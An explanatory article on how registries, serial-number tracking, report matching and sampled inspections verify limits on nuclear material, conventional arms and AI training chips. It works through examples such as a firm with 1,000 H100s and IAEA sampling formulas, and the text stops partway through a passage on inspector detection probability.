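# Registries and periodic inspections for verifying limits on weapons and computing hardware

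## What registries and inspections are meant to verify

In arms control and regulation, verification means checking whether people are keeping to a limit. Two of its main tools are registries, which list the controlled items and who holds them, and inspections, in which officials check in person. States use both for nuclear material, many countries register privately owned firearms, and in the 2020s researchers have proposed both for the specialised chips that companies use to train artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

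When a treaty caps the number of missile launchers each member may keep, or a law forbids training AI models above a certain size, the body in charge at first has only the parties' promises to comply. It has to learn what each party declares it holds, then whether those declarations are true, then whether anyone has left something out. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a verification mechanism as a process or tool that gives one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. No mechanism can provide certainty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2022) acknowledges in its *Safeguards Glossary* that absolute assurance is impossible and aims for "credible assurances" instead.

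### The basic terms

A registry in the strict sense is a maintained list of controlled items that gives at least the identity, holder and location of each, with a duty to report changes. Each entry begins as a declaration, a holder's or state's own statement of what it has, so a new registry is a collection of unchecked claims. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists a measure under which owners and data-centre operators would register their AI chips and the chips' locations with a central regulator, and update the entry at every sale. Balwit, writing in the magazine Asterisk in 2023, would also include damaged and retired chips, since otherwise a holder could explain any missing chip as scrap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a registry that follows each chip from fabrication to destruction, and compares it to the accounts states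 keep of nuclear material.

A periodic inspection is an on-site check that officials repeat on fixed or random dates, usually at sites the holder has declared. In the IAEA's version, called a routine inspection, inspectors compare the state's reports with the operator's records and then check the location, identity, quantity and composition of the nuclear material itself. They may go only to points in the plant that the agency and the state have agreed on.

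A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a site suspected of a violation, whether or not the site was declared. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member state request one at any facility or location on another member's territory. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its border. The requesting state must provide the information behind its suspicion, and three quarters of the treaty's Executive Council can stop a request they consider frivolous or abusive.

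A declaration is correct if what it states is true, and complete if it covers everything the holder had to declare. Inspectors can test correctness by visiting the declared address and comparing what they find with the declaration. No single visit can establish completeness, because undeclared items could be in any other building in the country. In 1993, the IAEA started a programme to improve its checks of both correctness and completeness, after undeclared nuclear material and activities had been discovered in some states with comprehensive safeguards agreements.

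Several other instruments have similar names but give a regulator something different. A licence, for example, gives permission for an activity. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and require official approval and monitoring for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total over a training run measures the run's size. A company with such an approval has told the authorities about one run, but not necessarily about every chip it owns.

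A registry can also list companies or factories instead of individual chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that chip factories and suppliers report their production volumes and sales to an international body, whose inspectors would compare the figures with factory logs and customs papers. A regulator would learn from these reports how many chips left the factory and who bought them first, but would still need an entry for a particular chip to find it after it had been resold.

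Some transparency reports are voluntary. Since 1993 the IAEA has run a scheme in which states may report nuclear material and equipment that their agreements do not require them to report. Some states also publish yearly figures for their civil plutonium under guidelines from 1997. These reports are useful, but a state that does not take part in the voluntary scheme breaks no rule, so its lack of reports is not evidence of a violation.

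### Three ways to break the rule

A holder can divert a registered item by moving it to a forbidden holder, place or use. It can keep undeclared stock, meaning items that never entered the registry. It can also leave a registered item where it should be and do forbidden work with it. Strictly, this last case is also diversion, but it is clearer to call it forbidden use and keep the word "diversion" for cases where the item itself moves.

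The IAEA divides its task in nearly the same way. In a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, it tries to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared plants, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. In its example of misuse, an operator secretly irradiates uranium targets in a safeguarded reactor to produce plutonium and then removes them, while the reactor's entry in the list of declared plants remains accurate.

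For AI, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the problem by use. A verifier has to establish that the declared uses of large amounts of computing are what the operator says they are, that the operator has accounted for all the work of its known data centres, and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. Diversion has no separate heading because a diverted chip becomes part of somebody's hidden stock once it reaches its new owner. It is still worth distinguishing from hidden stock that was never registered, because a diverted chip leaves a gap in the registry and is therefore easier to catch.

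### A firm with 1,000 chips

Suppose a firm registers 1,000 H100s, the Nvidia model that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Scher and colleagues give a price of about 500,000 dollars for 16 H100s, so 1,000 cost about 31 million dollars. They draw roughly one megawatt, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and fit in one building. The registry lists each chip's serial number, the firm's name and the building's address. The rules forbid unreported transfers, unregistered chips and training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP.

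The firm could now break any one of three rules. It could secretly sell 50 of its 1,000 registered chips, acquire 200 more without registering them, or keep all 1,000 in place and train a forbidden model on them. In the table, "site visit alone" means that inspectors arrive without any list.

| Violation | Registry alone | Site visit alone | Registry and site visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 registered chips sold in secret | 1,000 chips on the list, as before | 950 chips, and no figure to compare them with | 50 serial numbers missing |
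| 200 unregistered chips in the same building | 1,000 chips on the list | 1,200 chips, with no way to tell which are illegal | 200 serial numbers too many |
| 200 unregistered chips in another building | 1,000 chips on the list | 1,000 chips | Everything matches |
| Forbidden training run on the registered chips | 1,000 chips on the list, all correct | 1,000 chips, all busy | Everything matches |

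Inspectors usually need a registry to interpret what they count on a site visit. An inspector who finds 950 items cannot tell that any are missing without knowing that there should be 1,000. If the limit is zero, the inspector needs no registry, because finding a single item proves a violation. Most proposals for chips allow people to own them, so inspectors would need a registry.

Even the first row of the table assumes an honest-looking building. The IAEA's catalogue of concealment methods includes borrowing material from another plant for the duration of an inspection and putting dummies in place of what is gone. Inspectors who read serial numbers are harder to fool with borrowed chips than inspectors who only count, and visits to several sites at once make borrowing harder still. (How many of the 1,000 they need to read is a matter of sampling.)

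More visits to the declared address won't find the 200 chips in the other building, so the regulator needs a second source of information. If the manufacturer also reports its sales, and lists 1,200 chips sold to the firm, the regulator can find the discrepancy by comparing that report with the firm's declaration. If the firm bought through an intermediary who reported nothing, the regulator has to rely on a tip, intelligence work or a suspicious electricity bill, followed by a challenge inspection. Inspectors looking for whole clandestine programmes face the same difficulty.

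Forbidden use is the case where both tools come up short, although the registry is not worthless there, because it allows a calculation. An H100 can perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Suppose the firm sustains 40 per cent of that:

$$\frac{10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}}{1{,}000 \times 0.4 \times 10^{15}\ \text{FLOP per second}} = 2.5 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 29\ \text{days}$$

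So the regulator knows that this firm could break the rule in about a month and that a firm with ten such chips would need almost eight years, but not whether either has done so. As Balwit points out, a company with many chips may have spread them over many small projects.

Closing the gap requires accounting for the work as well as the hardware, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The data centre records what its chips did, and verifiers test the record, for instance by re-running part of the work on machines that both sides trust. The operator then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. In the example, the forbidden run takes about 694,000 chip-hours, and the firm has 720,000 in a 30-day month. If the firm can account for 90 per cent of every month, it would need nine or ten months to accumulate enough unexplained chip-hours for a forbidden run. Scher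 and Thiergart think that the checking will be difficult, since it needs computing facilities that rival states both trust. The chips may also provide evidence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a RAND analysis according to which the H100 already has internal counters for operations, memory traffic and power, which engineers could adapt for the purpose.

### Why chips are a candidate at all

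Regulators can count chips because they are physical objects, unlike software and ideas, which are easily copied. Few organisations can make advanced chips. Balwit put the number of capable factories in 2023 at fewer than two dozen worldwide, and noted that manufacturers already mark their chips with unique numbers that are fairly hard to remove. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that a cheat could hardly build its own factory to produce untraced "ghost chips" near the state of the art. If every advanced chip has to come from one of a few known factories, a registry that records chips as they leave the factory can in principle be complete from the start, unlike a firearms registry created when people already have guns at home.

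Training a leading model, the activity that worries regulators, is also a large operation that takes thousands of chips, usually in big data centres. The size of a training run in FLOP can be calculated from the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows at what size a model becomes dangerous, and they deliberately set their limit low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times as much computing as they would allow.

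Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips over registering only data centres, because hidden data centres may be hard to find, developers are learning to train one model across many sites, and the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

Chips differ a good deal in power, so a limit needs a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, the amount of computing capacity expressed as the number of H100s that would supply it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from a research group that tracks the industry, calculates it as

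$$\text{H100-equivalents} = \text{number of chips} \times \frac{\text{peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip}}{\text{peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100}}$$

By this measure, 1,000 of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2,300 H100-equivalents, while 1,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips count as about 670. A rule that counted chips would treat the two holdings alike. But the measure is based on chip specifications, and Epoch AI warns that real performance can differ from them.

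Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so a regulator could cover most of it by inspecting five companies. The rest would be harder to inspect, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists the owner of a significant minority of capacity only as "Other".

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

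Most chip proposals borrow from nuclear safeguards, and chips differ from nuclear material in two ways that matter for everything that follows.

Companies sell chips by the million. You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, estimate that Amazon alone had deployed two to three million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total in January 2026 at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The firm in the example holds less than a fifteen-thousandth of that. Most public sales estimates are uncertain by about a factor of two, so nobody could use them to detect the loss of 1,000 chips, or even 100,000. The IAEA, by contrast, plans its inspections to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly the amount at which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb.

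The other difference is that the same chip can do both permitted and forbidden work. Nuclear material is also dual-use, but a state must physically change it to make a weapon. The IAEA estimates that turning the plutonium in spent reactor fuel into finished metal components takes one to three months, so inspectors can time their visits to fall within that period. The owner of a data centre can switch from answering customers' questions to training a forbidden model by loading different software, and switch back before the inspectors arrive.

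## What a registry can detect without inspections

Without inspections, a regulator can find only violations in which chips change hands or disappear, because records don't show what a data centre's chips are computing. It looks for these violations by comparing each holder's quarterly figures with those from the previous quarter, and each seller's account of a sale with the buyer's.

### Serial numbers and the stock balance

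A holder can easily get round a registry that records only quantities. A firm with 1,000 registered chips can sell 50, buy 50 unregistered ones and go on declaring 1,000. If the registry lists serial numbers, the firm must either declare the 50 new numbers and explain where those chips came from, or keep declaring the 50 old ones in the hope that nobody else registers them. If the new owner does register them, a simple database search will find the duplicates.

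Serial numbers also let officials trace an item that turns up somewhere unexpected. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, counted 1,740 requests to trace small arms in a set of national reports for 2024. Of these, 82 per cent were answered and 62 per cent led to a successful trace, mostly because of efficient work in Jamaica and Burkina Faso.

The basic check on a holder's own figures is the stock balance:

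$$\text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{transfers} - \text{losses} = \text{closing stock}$$

A cloud company that starts the quarter with 1,000 chips, receives 400, sells 100 and scraps 20 should finish with 1,280. If it counts only 1,230, then 50 are unaccounted for, and an honest company will want to know what happened to them as much as the regulator does. But a company that secretly sold the 50 will declare 1,280. This check tests whether the company's numbers agree with one another, so on its own it is better at catching theft by employees than fraud by the owner.

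Checking whether a company's reported figures add up is a better test when other parties supply some of the numbers. The manufacturer can confirm the receipts, the next buyer can confirm the transfers, and a recycling firm can confirm the losses. Without inspections, the regulator still has to rely on the company's own report of its closing stock.

### When two reports disagree

Suppose the manufacturer reports that it shipped 450 chips to the company during the quarter, while the company reports receiving 400. The company's stock balance still comes out at exactly 1,280, but the regulator now has 50 chips to explain. Most of the possible explanations are innocent:

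- The last 50 chips left the factory on 30 March and arrived on 4 April.
- The manufacturer reported the sales it had approved, and the company reported deliveries.
- The two sides counted different things, for instance because only one of them thought that the registry covered a certain model.
- The company sent 50 faulty chips back and left them out of its receipts.
- The chips went to a subsidiary that files its own report.
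- Somebody filled in the form wrongly.

Governments have made several of these mistakes when reporting their imports and exports of major weapons to the UN Register of Conventional Arms. *Developing the UN Register* (Chalmers and Greene, 1997) attributes the register's discrepancies to clerical errors, different readings of the weapon categories and different national definitions of when a transfer takes place. For example, Turkmenistan reported exporting 530 battle tanks to Russia in 1996, but Russia reported receiving none. Chalmers and Greene suspect that Turkmenistan submitted a list of its own army's equipment.

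To sort the innocent cases from the others, the regulator can ask the manufacturer for the serial numbers of all 450 chips and see whether the missing 50 travelled together. It can also wait. Let $S_i$ be the number of chips the seller reports shipping in quarter $i$, and $R_i$ the number the buyer reports receiving. The cumulative gap after $n$ quarters is

$$G_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (S_i - R_i)$$

In the next quarter the manufacturer ships 400 chips. If the missing 50 were only late, the company reports receiving 450 and the gap closes. If somebody diverted them, the company reports receiving 400 and the gap stays at 50. Diverting 50 chips every quarter produces a gap of 200 within a year, but late deliveries can never produce a gap larger than the number of chips in transit at one time.

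If the gap persists, the regulator still can't tell from the two records who is responsible. The company may have received all 450 chips and hidden 50, or the manufacturer may have sent 50 to a forbidden customer and put the company's name on the paperwork. To find out which happened, the regulator needs a third record, such as the carrier's delivery receipt or proof of payment.

### What a chip registry would contain

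In 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, had no reliable way of knowing where exported AI chips were supposed to be, according to *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper by Fist and Grunewald for the Center for a New American Security. They propose that the bureau start a registry of exported chips. To get a licence, which the bureau would normally grant, exporters would have to supply the data, as they already do for certain high-performance computers. Owners would then have to report every chip they resold, destroyed or lost.

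Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would make governments responsible for reporting. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would give an international technical body a register of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, and would update it at least every 90 days. It would also announce any planned transfer 14 days ahead and wait for approval. For a transfer across a border, the sending and receiving states would both have to coordinate with the technical body on route, custody and receipt, so two governments would report on the same shipment.

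*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a global compute supply registry that would add technical specifications to chipmakers' production and sales reports, but the registry could not track a chip after its first buyer resold it. A companion system would track each chip from owner to owner using a cryptographic identifier built into the hardware or tied to the chip's firmware (the software that controls its basic functions).

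The table combines the fields from the three proposals.

| Field | Who would supply it | What the regulator could check |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number or cryptographic identifier | Manufacturer | Whether a chip appears twice or has vanished from the list |
| Model and specifications | Manufacturer | Whether the rule covers the chip, and how many H100-equivalents it adds |
| Present and earlier owners | Seller and buyer, separately | Whether both report the same sale |
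| Location | Holder | Whether the chip is where the rules allow it to be |
| Connections between chips | Holder | Whether many small groups in fact form one large cluster |
| Declared use | Holder | Very little, without records of the work |
| Loss or destruction | Holder, with a witness | Whether a "scrapped" chip is back in service |

The other proposals have gaps too. An export registry would have no entry for a chip that an American firm bought in the United States and then smuggled out. Under the 90-day rule, a holder could smuggle a chip out the day after an update and not have to lie about it for almost three months.

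Holders could falsely claim that missing chips had been scrapped, and the stock balance would still add up. Scher and colleagues would count every broken or surplus chip as working until officials had supervised its destruction and issued a certificate. They would also forbid holders to salvage parts without permission.

### Starting the record at the factory

The best place to begin a chip's record is the factory. A new production line has an opening stock of zero, whereas a holder who joins a registry with chips already in the building can declare any opening stock it likes. Every later entry can refer back to a serial number that the manufacturer assigned before any buyer had a reason to hide the chip. Manufacturers also need accurate production and sales records to run their business. Chips sold before the registry existed are a separate problem.

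Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, monitoring would start with fabrication and cover the production of processors and high-bandwidth memory, as well as testing, packaging and assembly. Production would stop at any factory where officials could not track the chips. Covering so many stages gives the regulator more reports to compare. Suppose a chip needs six memory stacks, and the memory suppliers report delivering 600,000 stacks, enough for 100,000 chips. If the assembler reports 96,000 finished chips, it has to account for the other 24,000 stacks.

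An assembler can explain missing chips as rejects, because some chips always fail their tests. If it handles 100,000 chips and 2 per cent fail, it can claim that 4 per cent failed and leave 2,000 good chips unregistered. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would have factories log every batch of wafers, the silicon discs from which they cut chips, and have inspectors compare the log with actual output. Factory records are the strongest in the chain, but they still depend on someone checking the rejected chips.

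### Arms registers without inspectors

Governments have exchanged reports on arms transfers for more than thirty years without inspectors to check them. The UN General Assembly set up the Register of Conventional Arms in December 1991, after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Each year the UN asks its members to list their imports and exports in seven categories, from battle tanks to missiles, but reporting is voluntary.

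The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms for 2017* (2019) found that barely a quarter of UN members were reporting to the Register, the lowest level since 1993, and that participation was especially poor in regions with tension and conflict. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs nevertheless estimates that the Register captures around 90 per cent of the global arms trade by volume, because the largest exporters report fairly consistently.

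Participation has gone up and down. *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers* (Holtom, Mensah and Nicolin, 2022) counts 124 reports in 2001 and 37 by the middle of 2022. Much of the fall came from states with nothing to declare that stopped submitting blank forms. These forms made up 59 per cent of submissions in the early 2000s and 10 per cent for 2020. They were useful because they put on record a claim of no imports, which an exporter's entry could contradict.

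The figures have since recovered somewhat. *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026), a presentation from the Arms Trade Treaty secretariat, lists 72 reports to the Register for 2025 as of 23 August 2026, from 37 per cent of UN members. This may be partly because treaty members can now have their treaty reports passed on to the Register, as 41 did for 2025. The General Assembly asked again for universal participation in December 2025, according to UNODA's *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026).

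The Arms Trade Treaty, adopted in 2013, legally requires a similar report. Its members must report their authorised or actual arms exports and imports by 31 May each year. According to Nijs, 70 of the 115 members that owed a report for 2025 (61 per cent) had sent one by late August 2026, and only 41 per cent had done so on time. Some reports arrive years late, so the reporting rate for 2015 rose from 72 per cent when members first met to review it to 87 per cent now. Members kept 30 per cent of the 2025 reports from the public, although other members can read them. Only 33 of the 50 largest arms exporters have joined the treaty, according to the ATT Secretariat.

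A missing report is not always a sign of concealment. *Ten Years of ATT Reporting* (Stohl and Bramlett, 2025) found that 23 members of the Arms Trade Treaty had never submitted a required annual report. Of the 41 members whose reports for 2024 were still missing in October 2025, 26 were among the world's least developed countries or small island states, and they probably failed to report more from a lack of staff than from a wish to hide something. But France's report was also missing, and a lack of staff probably doesn't explain that. Published reports can be incomplete too. Of the 50 states that published a report for 2024, 15 said they had withheld some information, which the treaty allows for commercial or security reasons. The Netherlands, for instance, left out the number of F-16 fighters it had sent to Ukraine.

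Incomplete participation makes it hard to match reports, because both sides of a sale have to file one. According to Inter Press Service's *U.N. Prepares for Overhaul of Arms Trade Reporting* (2014), exporters reported about 760 battle tanks to the Register in 2012, and importers reported about 446. Importers are generally less willing to report, so the gap of 314 doesn't necessarily mean that tanks went missing. Chalmers and Greene compared the reports sale by sale. In 1997 exporters reported 152 separate transfers. Of these, 96 went to states that also took part in the Register, and the importer's entry agreed in only 40 cases. Importers therefore confirmed 42 per cent of the transfers where both sides took part, and about a quarter of all reported exports.

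The rate was still about 40 per cent a year later, as Chalmers and Greene (1999), in *The UN Register of Conventional Arms*, report. For the United States, the largest exporter, it was 24 per cent. They thought that the discrepancies rarely came from an intention to mislead. But honest errors on this scale also protect the dishonest. Suppose that one sale in a hundred is fraudulent, that every fraudulent sale produces a mismatch, and that 58 per cent of the honest ones do too. The chance that a given mismatch is a fraud is then

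$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.58} \approx 1.7\%$$

An investigator would have to look into about 59 mismatches to find one fraud. If the honest error rate were 2 per cent, about one mismatch in three would be a fraud. For a chip registry, this is the strongest argument for serial numbers and a single definition of when a sale counts, because both reduce honest errors.

Comparing export and import reports has exposed errors in individual cases. South Africa at first reported exporting two Impala aircraft to Cameroon in 1997, but Cameroon reported importing six. South Africa checked its records, found its mistake and sent the UN a correction.

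Matching fails when the buyer is outside the registry. France delivered an estimated 24 Mirage fighters and three frigates to Taiwan in 1997, about 62 per cent of its arms exports that year, and mentioned none of them in its report to the Register. The UN does not ask Taiwan for a report, so there was no importer's report to compare with France's. The United States did list its sales to Taiwan, and China stopped reporting in protest.

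The Register also can't be used to check whether a state's weapons stocks match what it has produced, imported and exported. States report transfers, but they report existing holdings and domestic production only if they choose to. Holtom and colleagues found that only four states had included domestically produced weapons in their 2022 submissions. A country that builds its own tanks can double its tank fleet without the Register recording any of them. A chip registry that recorded chips at the factory would not have this gap.

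### Whether a registry deters when nobody checks it

The arms registers give little support to the hope of some registry supporters that the duty to report will discourage violations by itself. Twenty-three members of the Arms Trade Treaty have never filed an annual report and are still members. A true entry also did not prevent one well-known diversion. In its report for 2007, Ukraine listed tanks, artillery and small arms that it had delivered to Kenya. In 2008 pirates seized a ship carrying more Ukrainian weapons to Kenya, and journalists and arms specialists then established that at least some of the arms sent to Kenya had gone on to South Sudan. Holtom and colleagues credit Ukraine's entry with making a public debate possible, but the entry had this effect only after the seizure drew attention to the trade.

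This evidence is weak, because nobody can count the deals that governments gave up for fear of having to report them. The Register's effect on record-keeping and export controls is easier to see. Before it existed, even some major exporters did not compile figures on their yearly arms transfers, and Chalmers and Greene report that many governments built or improved their export control systems to fill in the form.

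The Kenyan case suggests how a registry that nobody routinely checks could still deter. The violator runs the risk that an item will come to light by accident and that someone will then open the records. Suppose a broker earns an extra 10,000 dollars on each chip he diverts, that 2 per cent of diverted chips come to official attention through a customs search, a repair or an informer, and that officials trace 62 per cent of those, as in the small-arms figures above. The chance of exposure is $0.02 \times 0.62 = 1.24$ per cent per chip, so the penalty would have to exceed 800,000 dollars a chip to make a single sale unprofitable. For a broker who sells 50, the chance that officials trace at least one is

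$$1 - (1 - 0.0124)^{50} \approx 46\%$$

All the figures except the tracing rate are invented, and the calculation assumes that each chip is discovered independently, which is doubtful if all 50 end up in the same building. Still, the results suggest that a registry would deter bulk diversion more than it would deter the sale of a few chips. Without a registry the tracing rate would be much lower, and if nobody ever opened the records it would be zero. So the claim is plausible if "nobody checks" only means that there are no scheduled checks, but false if it means that nobody will ever look.

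### What a false entry costs

A dishonest holder can easily enter a false number in a registry. Defenders of registries can reply that lying about a sale requires both the buyer and the seller to lie, and that investigators can later use each dated false entry as evidence.

The strength of this reply depends on which lie the cloud company tells. If it claims to have sold 50 chips to another registered firm, that firm must confirm the purchase and keep accounting for 50 chips it doesn't have. If it claims to have scrapped them, it needs a destruction certificate, which a careless or corrupt official would have to issue. Both lies involve another person who may later reveal what happened.

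But a cheater may easily get a second party to file a matching false report. A seller can set up the buying company itself, or one side can copy the other's report. In the UN Register's first five years, Iran's reports always exactly matched the ones its suppliers had already submitted. Chalmers and Greene warn that consistently perfect matches can be a sign that two states agreed on their reports beforehand. A registry could make copying harder by collecting both reports before showing either to the other side.

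The company's safest lie is to say that it still has the 50 chips. It needs no accomplice, because nobody else reports on what is in its building. If the real buyer is outside the registry, no second entry for the chips will appear. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests denying firmware updates to those who break the rules, which might lead some of the new owners to reveal a serial number. It also states that without routine and credible verification, a system for tracking chips may be merely symbolic. To disprove the company's entry, the regulator has to send someone to read the serial numbers.

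## How many items inspectors must check

Inspectors can catch a company that has secretly sold 50 of its 1,000 chips without checking every chip. Each time they pick a serial number at random and ask to see that chip, there is a 5 per cent chance that the company can't produce it. After a few dozen requests, the company will probably have failed at least once.

### The basic formula

Let $S$ be the number of chips in the registry and $N$ the number that are missing or misused. Assume for now that an inspector who looks at a chip can always tell whether something is wrong. A single random check then finds nothing wrong with probability $1 - N/S$. If the checks are independent of one another, all $n$ of them find nothing with probability $(1 - N/S)^n$, so the detection probability is

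$$p = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{N}{S}\right)^n$$

Solving for $n$ gives the number of checks needed for a chosen detection probability:

$$n = \frac{\ln(1 - p)}{\ln(1 - N/S)}$$

With 50 of 1,000 chips missing, 45 checks give a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one gap, and 90 checks give a 99 per cent chance. For a given chance of detection, the number of checks depends only on the ratio $N/S$. A stock of a million chips with 5 per cent missing would also need 45 checks for a 90 per cent chance, so sampling is attractive for very large stocks.

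The checks aren't strictly independent, because inspectors wouldn't draw the same chip twice. Each intact chip they find makes the next one slightly more likely to be missing, and after 950 intact chips the next is certain to be missing. The exact calculation for this company gives 44 checks instead of 45, so the simple formula slightly overestimates the number needed.

### How nuclear inspectors calculate it

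Nuclear inspectors use a closely related formula, which the IAEA (1982) derived in a statistical manual for its safeguards staff. It starts from the missing items. If inspectors draw $n$ of $S$ items, any particular missing item escapes the sample with probability $1 - n/S$, and all $N$ of them escape with a probability of about $(1 - n/S)^N$. Setting this equal to $1 - p$ gives

$$n = S\left[1 - (1 - p)^{1/N}\right]$$

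For nuclear material, $N$ is the amount whose loss the inspectors want to detect, divided by the average amount in one item. One of the manual's examples is a fuel plant with 12,000 items, each containing 20 kilograms of uranium. To remove 1,500 kilograms, a cheat would have to empty 75 items, and inspectors need to check 470 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. In another example, a plant holds 360 items of powder, each containing 0.375 kilograms of plutonium. A cheat could collect 8 kilograms from about 21 items, and inspectors need to check 48.

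The inspectors therefore check 4 per cent of the uranium items but 13 per cent of the plutonium items. For a given detection probability, the share they must check depends almost entirely on how many items a cheat has to take. If he needs only a few, a small sample can easily miss them all.

The manual shows that taking a little from each of several stores doesn't help a cheat if inspectors sample every store as though the whole loss might have happened there. Suppose he takes 400 kilograms from one store, 1,000 from another and 100 from a third. His chances of escaping detection in each are 45, 14 and 81 per cent, but his chance of escaping in all three is just under 5 per cent. A chip regulator could likewise divide its registry by country without adding to the total number of checks, since each country's sample would be in proportion to its stock. Even if the cheat can choose the stores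 that suit him best, the uranium sample rises only from 470 to 479.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection*, point out that the IAEA's approximations, which date from when inspectors worked out samples on hand-held calculators, make the samples larger than necessary. For the formula above, however, Krieger and Burr found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the exact method never saves more than three items in any case that matters for safeguards. That saving may matter when a laboratory has to analyse each item, but it is negligible for chips.

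### One million exported chips

Fist and Grunewald applied the basic formula to AI chips in their CNAS working paper on smuggling. They put the stock of exported chips under American controls in 2023 at about one million, and they wanted to detect the loss of 10,000, roughly enough for a large training cluster, with 90 per cent probability:

$$n = \frac{\ln(0.1)}{\ln(0.99)} \approx 229$$

For the same assurance in every six-month period, the Bureau of Industry and Security would need about 460 checks a year. Fist and Grunewald round this to one chip in 2,000 each year. The rule also works for a larger stock as long as 10,000 is still the number of chips worth catching, so ten million chips would need about 5,000 checks a year.

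Every two weeks, the bureau would draw serial numbers from the registry and tell the owners to send in those chips. The cheapest method would be for owners to mail them to one of about 30 American trade offices around the world. Staff there would read the identifier, look for tampering, check the parcel's receipts to confirm that it came from the right place, and return the chip within a day or two. The deadline would have to be short enough that no one could retrieve a chip from China or Russia in time. If an owner failed to send the chip, the bureau could investigate the owner and earlier owners, visit the site, or temporarily bar the firm from buying more.

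Fist and Grunewald regard on-site inspection as the best method, but think that posting chips for inspection would disturb data centres very little. They estimate that about 5 per cent of chips fail each year anyway, so inspections would add one to the roughly 100 in every 2,000 that operators already replace.

The 90 per cent figure is the chance that inspectors would find at least one chip missing if 10,000 had gone. With only 1,000 missing, the same 229 checks would still reveal a gap about one time in five, and an honest owner can also lose a chip. One missing chip is therefore a reason to investigate, but the bureau can infer little from it about the scale of any smuggling.

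A sample of this size is also unlikely to catch a firm that cheats on a small scale. A firm with 1,000 chips would have to send in one chip every two years on average. If it had sold 50, the bureau would have only about a 2 per cent chance of discovering a missing chip within a year. The programme would be good at detecting large losses overall, even if they were spread across 200 firms that had each sold 50 chips, but it would miss nearly all of those firms.

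The calculation treats all chips as equally risky. Fist and Grunewald suggest checking trusted cloud companies less often, and exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer while that part of the market stays small. If all 10,000 missing chips were in the riskiest quarter of the stock, about 56 checks there would be as likely to find one as 229 checks across the whole stock. But if the bureau trusted the wrong companies, it could check that quarter for years without finding any missing chips.

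### A stock of 22 million

The world's stock has grown a great deal since 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), smugglers had brought an estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly 3 per cent of the world total. This implies a total of about 22 million, or anywhere from 19 to 26 million because the percentage is rounded. The table applies the formula to this stock. Its entries are arithmetic, not estimates by Epoch AI, and they count each H100-equivalent as one chip. The last column is for inspectors who recognise a violation only half the time.

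| Stock | Missing | Checks for 90% detection | If inspectors recognise half of violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 45 | 91 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 229 | 459 |
| 22 million | 10,000 | about 5,100 | about 10,100 |
| 22 million | 660,000 | about 76 | about 152 |

If all the chips smuggled by the end of 2025 had been in a registry, 76 random checks would probably have revealed that some were missing. Detecting a loss of 10,000 chips from the same stock would take almost 70 times as many checks. The number of checks a regulator must make therefore depends heavily on how small a loss it wants to detect.

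Counting each H100-equivalent as one chip makes the inspectors' task look easier than it is if smugglers prefer the most powerful models, because fewer chips would be missing. Epoch AI counts one batch of about 50,000 allegedly missing chips, four fifths of them Nvidia B200s, as about 111,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, if 10,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled, only about 4,500 listed chips would be missing.

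Nuclear items also vary in content. Jaech and Donoho (1989) point out in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* that the IAEA's usual formula requires all items in a group to have the same weight, which is rarely exactly true. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines the effects of varying weights, which make even the number of items a cheat must empty uncertain. For chips, a simple remedy is for the regulator to make each chip's chance of selection proportional to its computing power, so that a B200 is selected more often than an H100. The chance of selecting a missing chip on each draw then equals the missing share of computing power, and the figures in the table hold.

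### When inspectors miss what is in front of them

An inspector may look at the right chip and fail to notice that anything is wrong. *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality* lists two probabilities that nuclear inspectors have to understand thoroughly, the probability of selecting a falsified item and the probability of identifying it as false. If $q$ is the probability of identification, then

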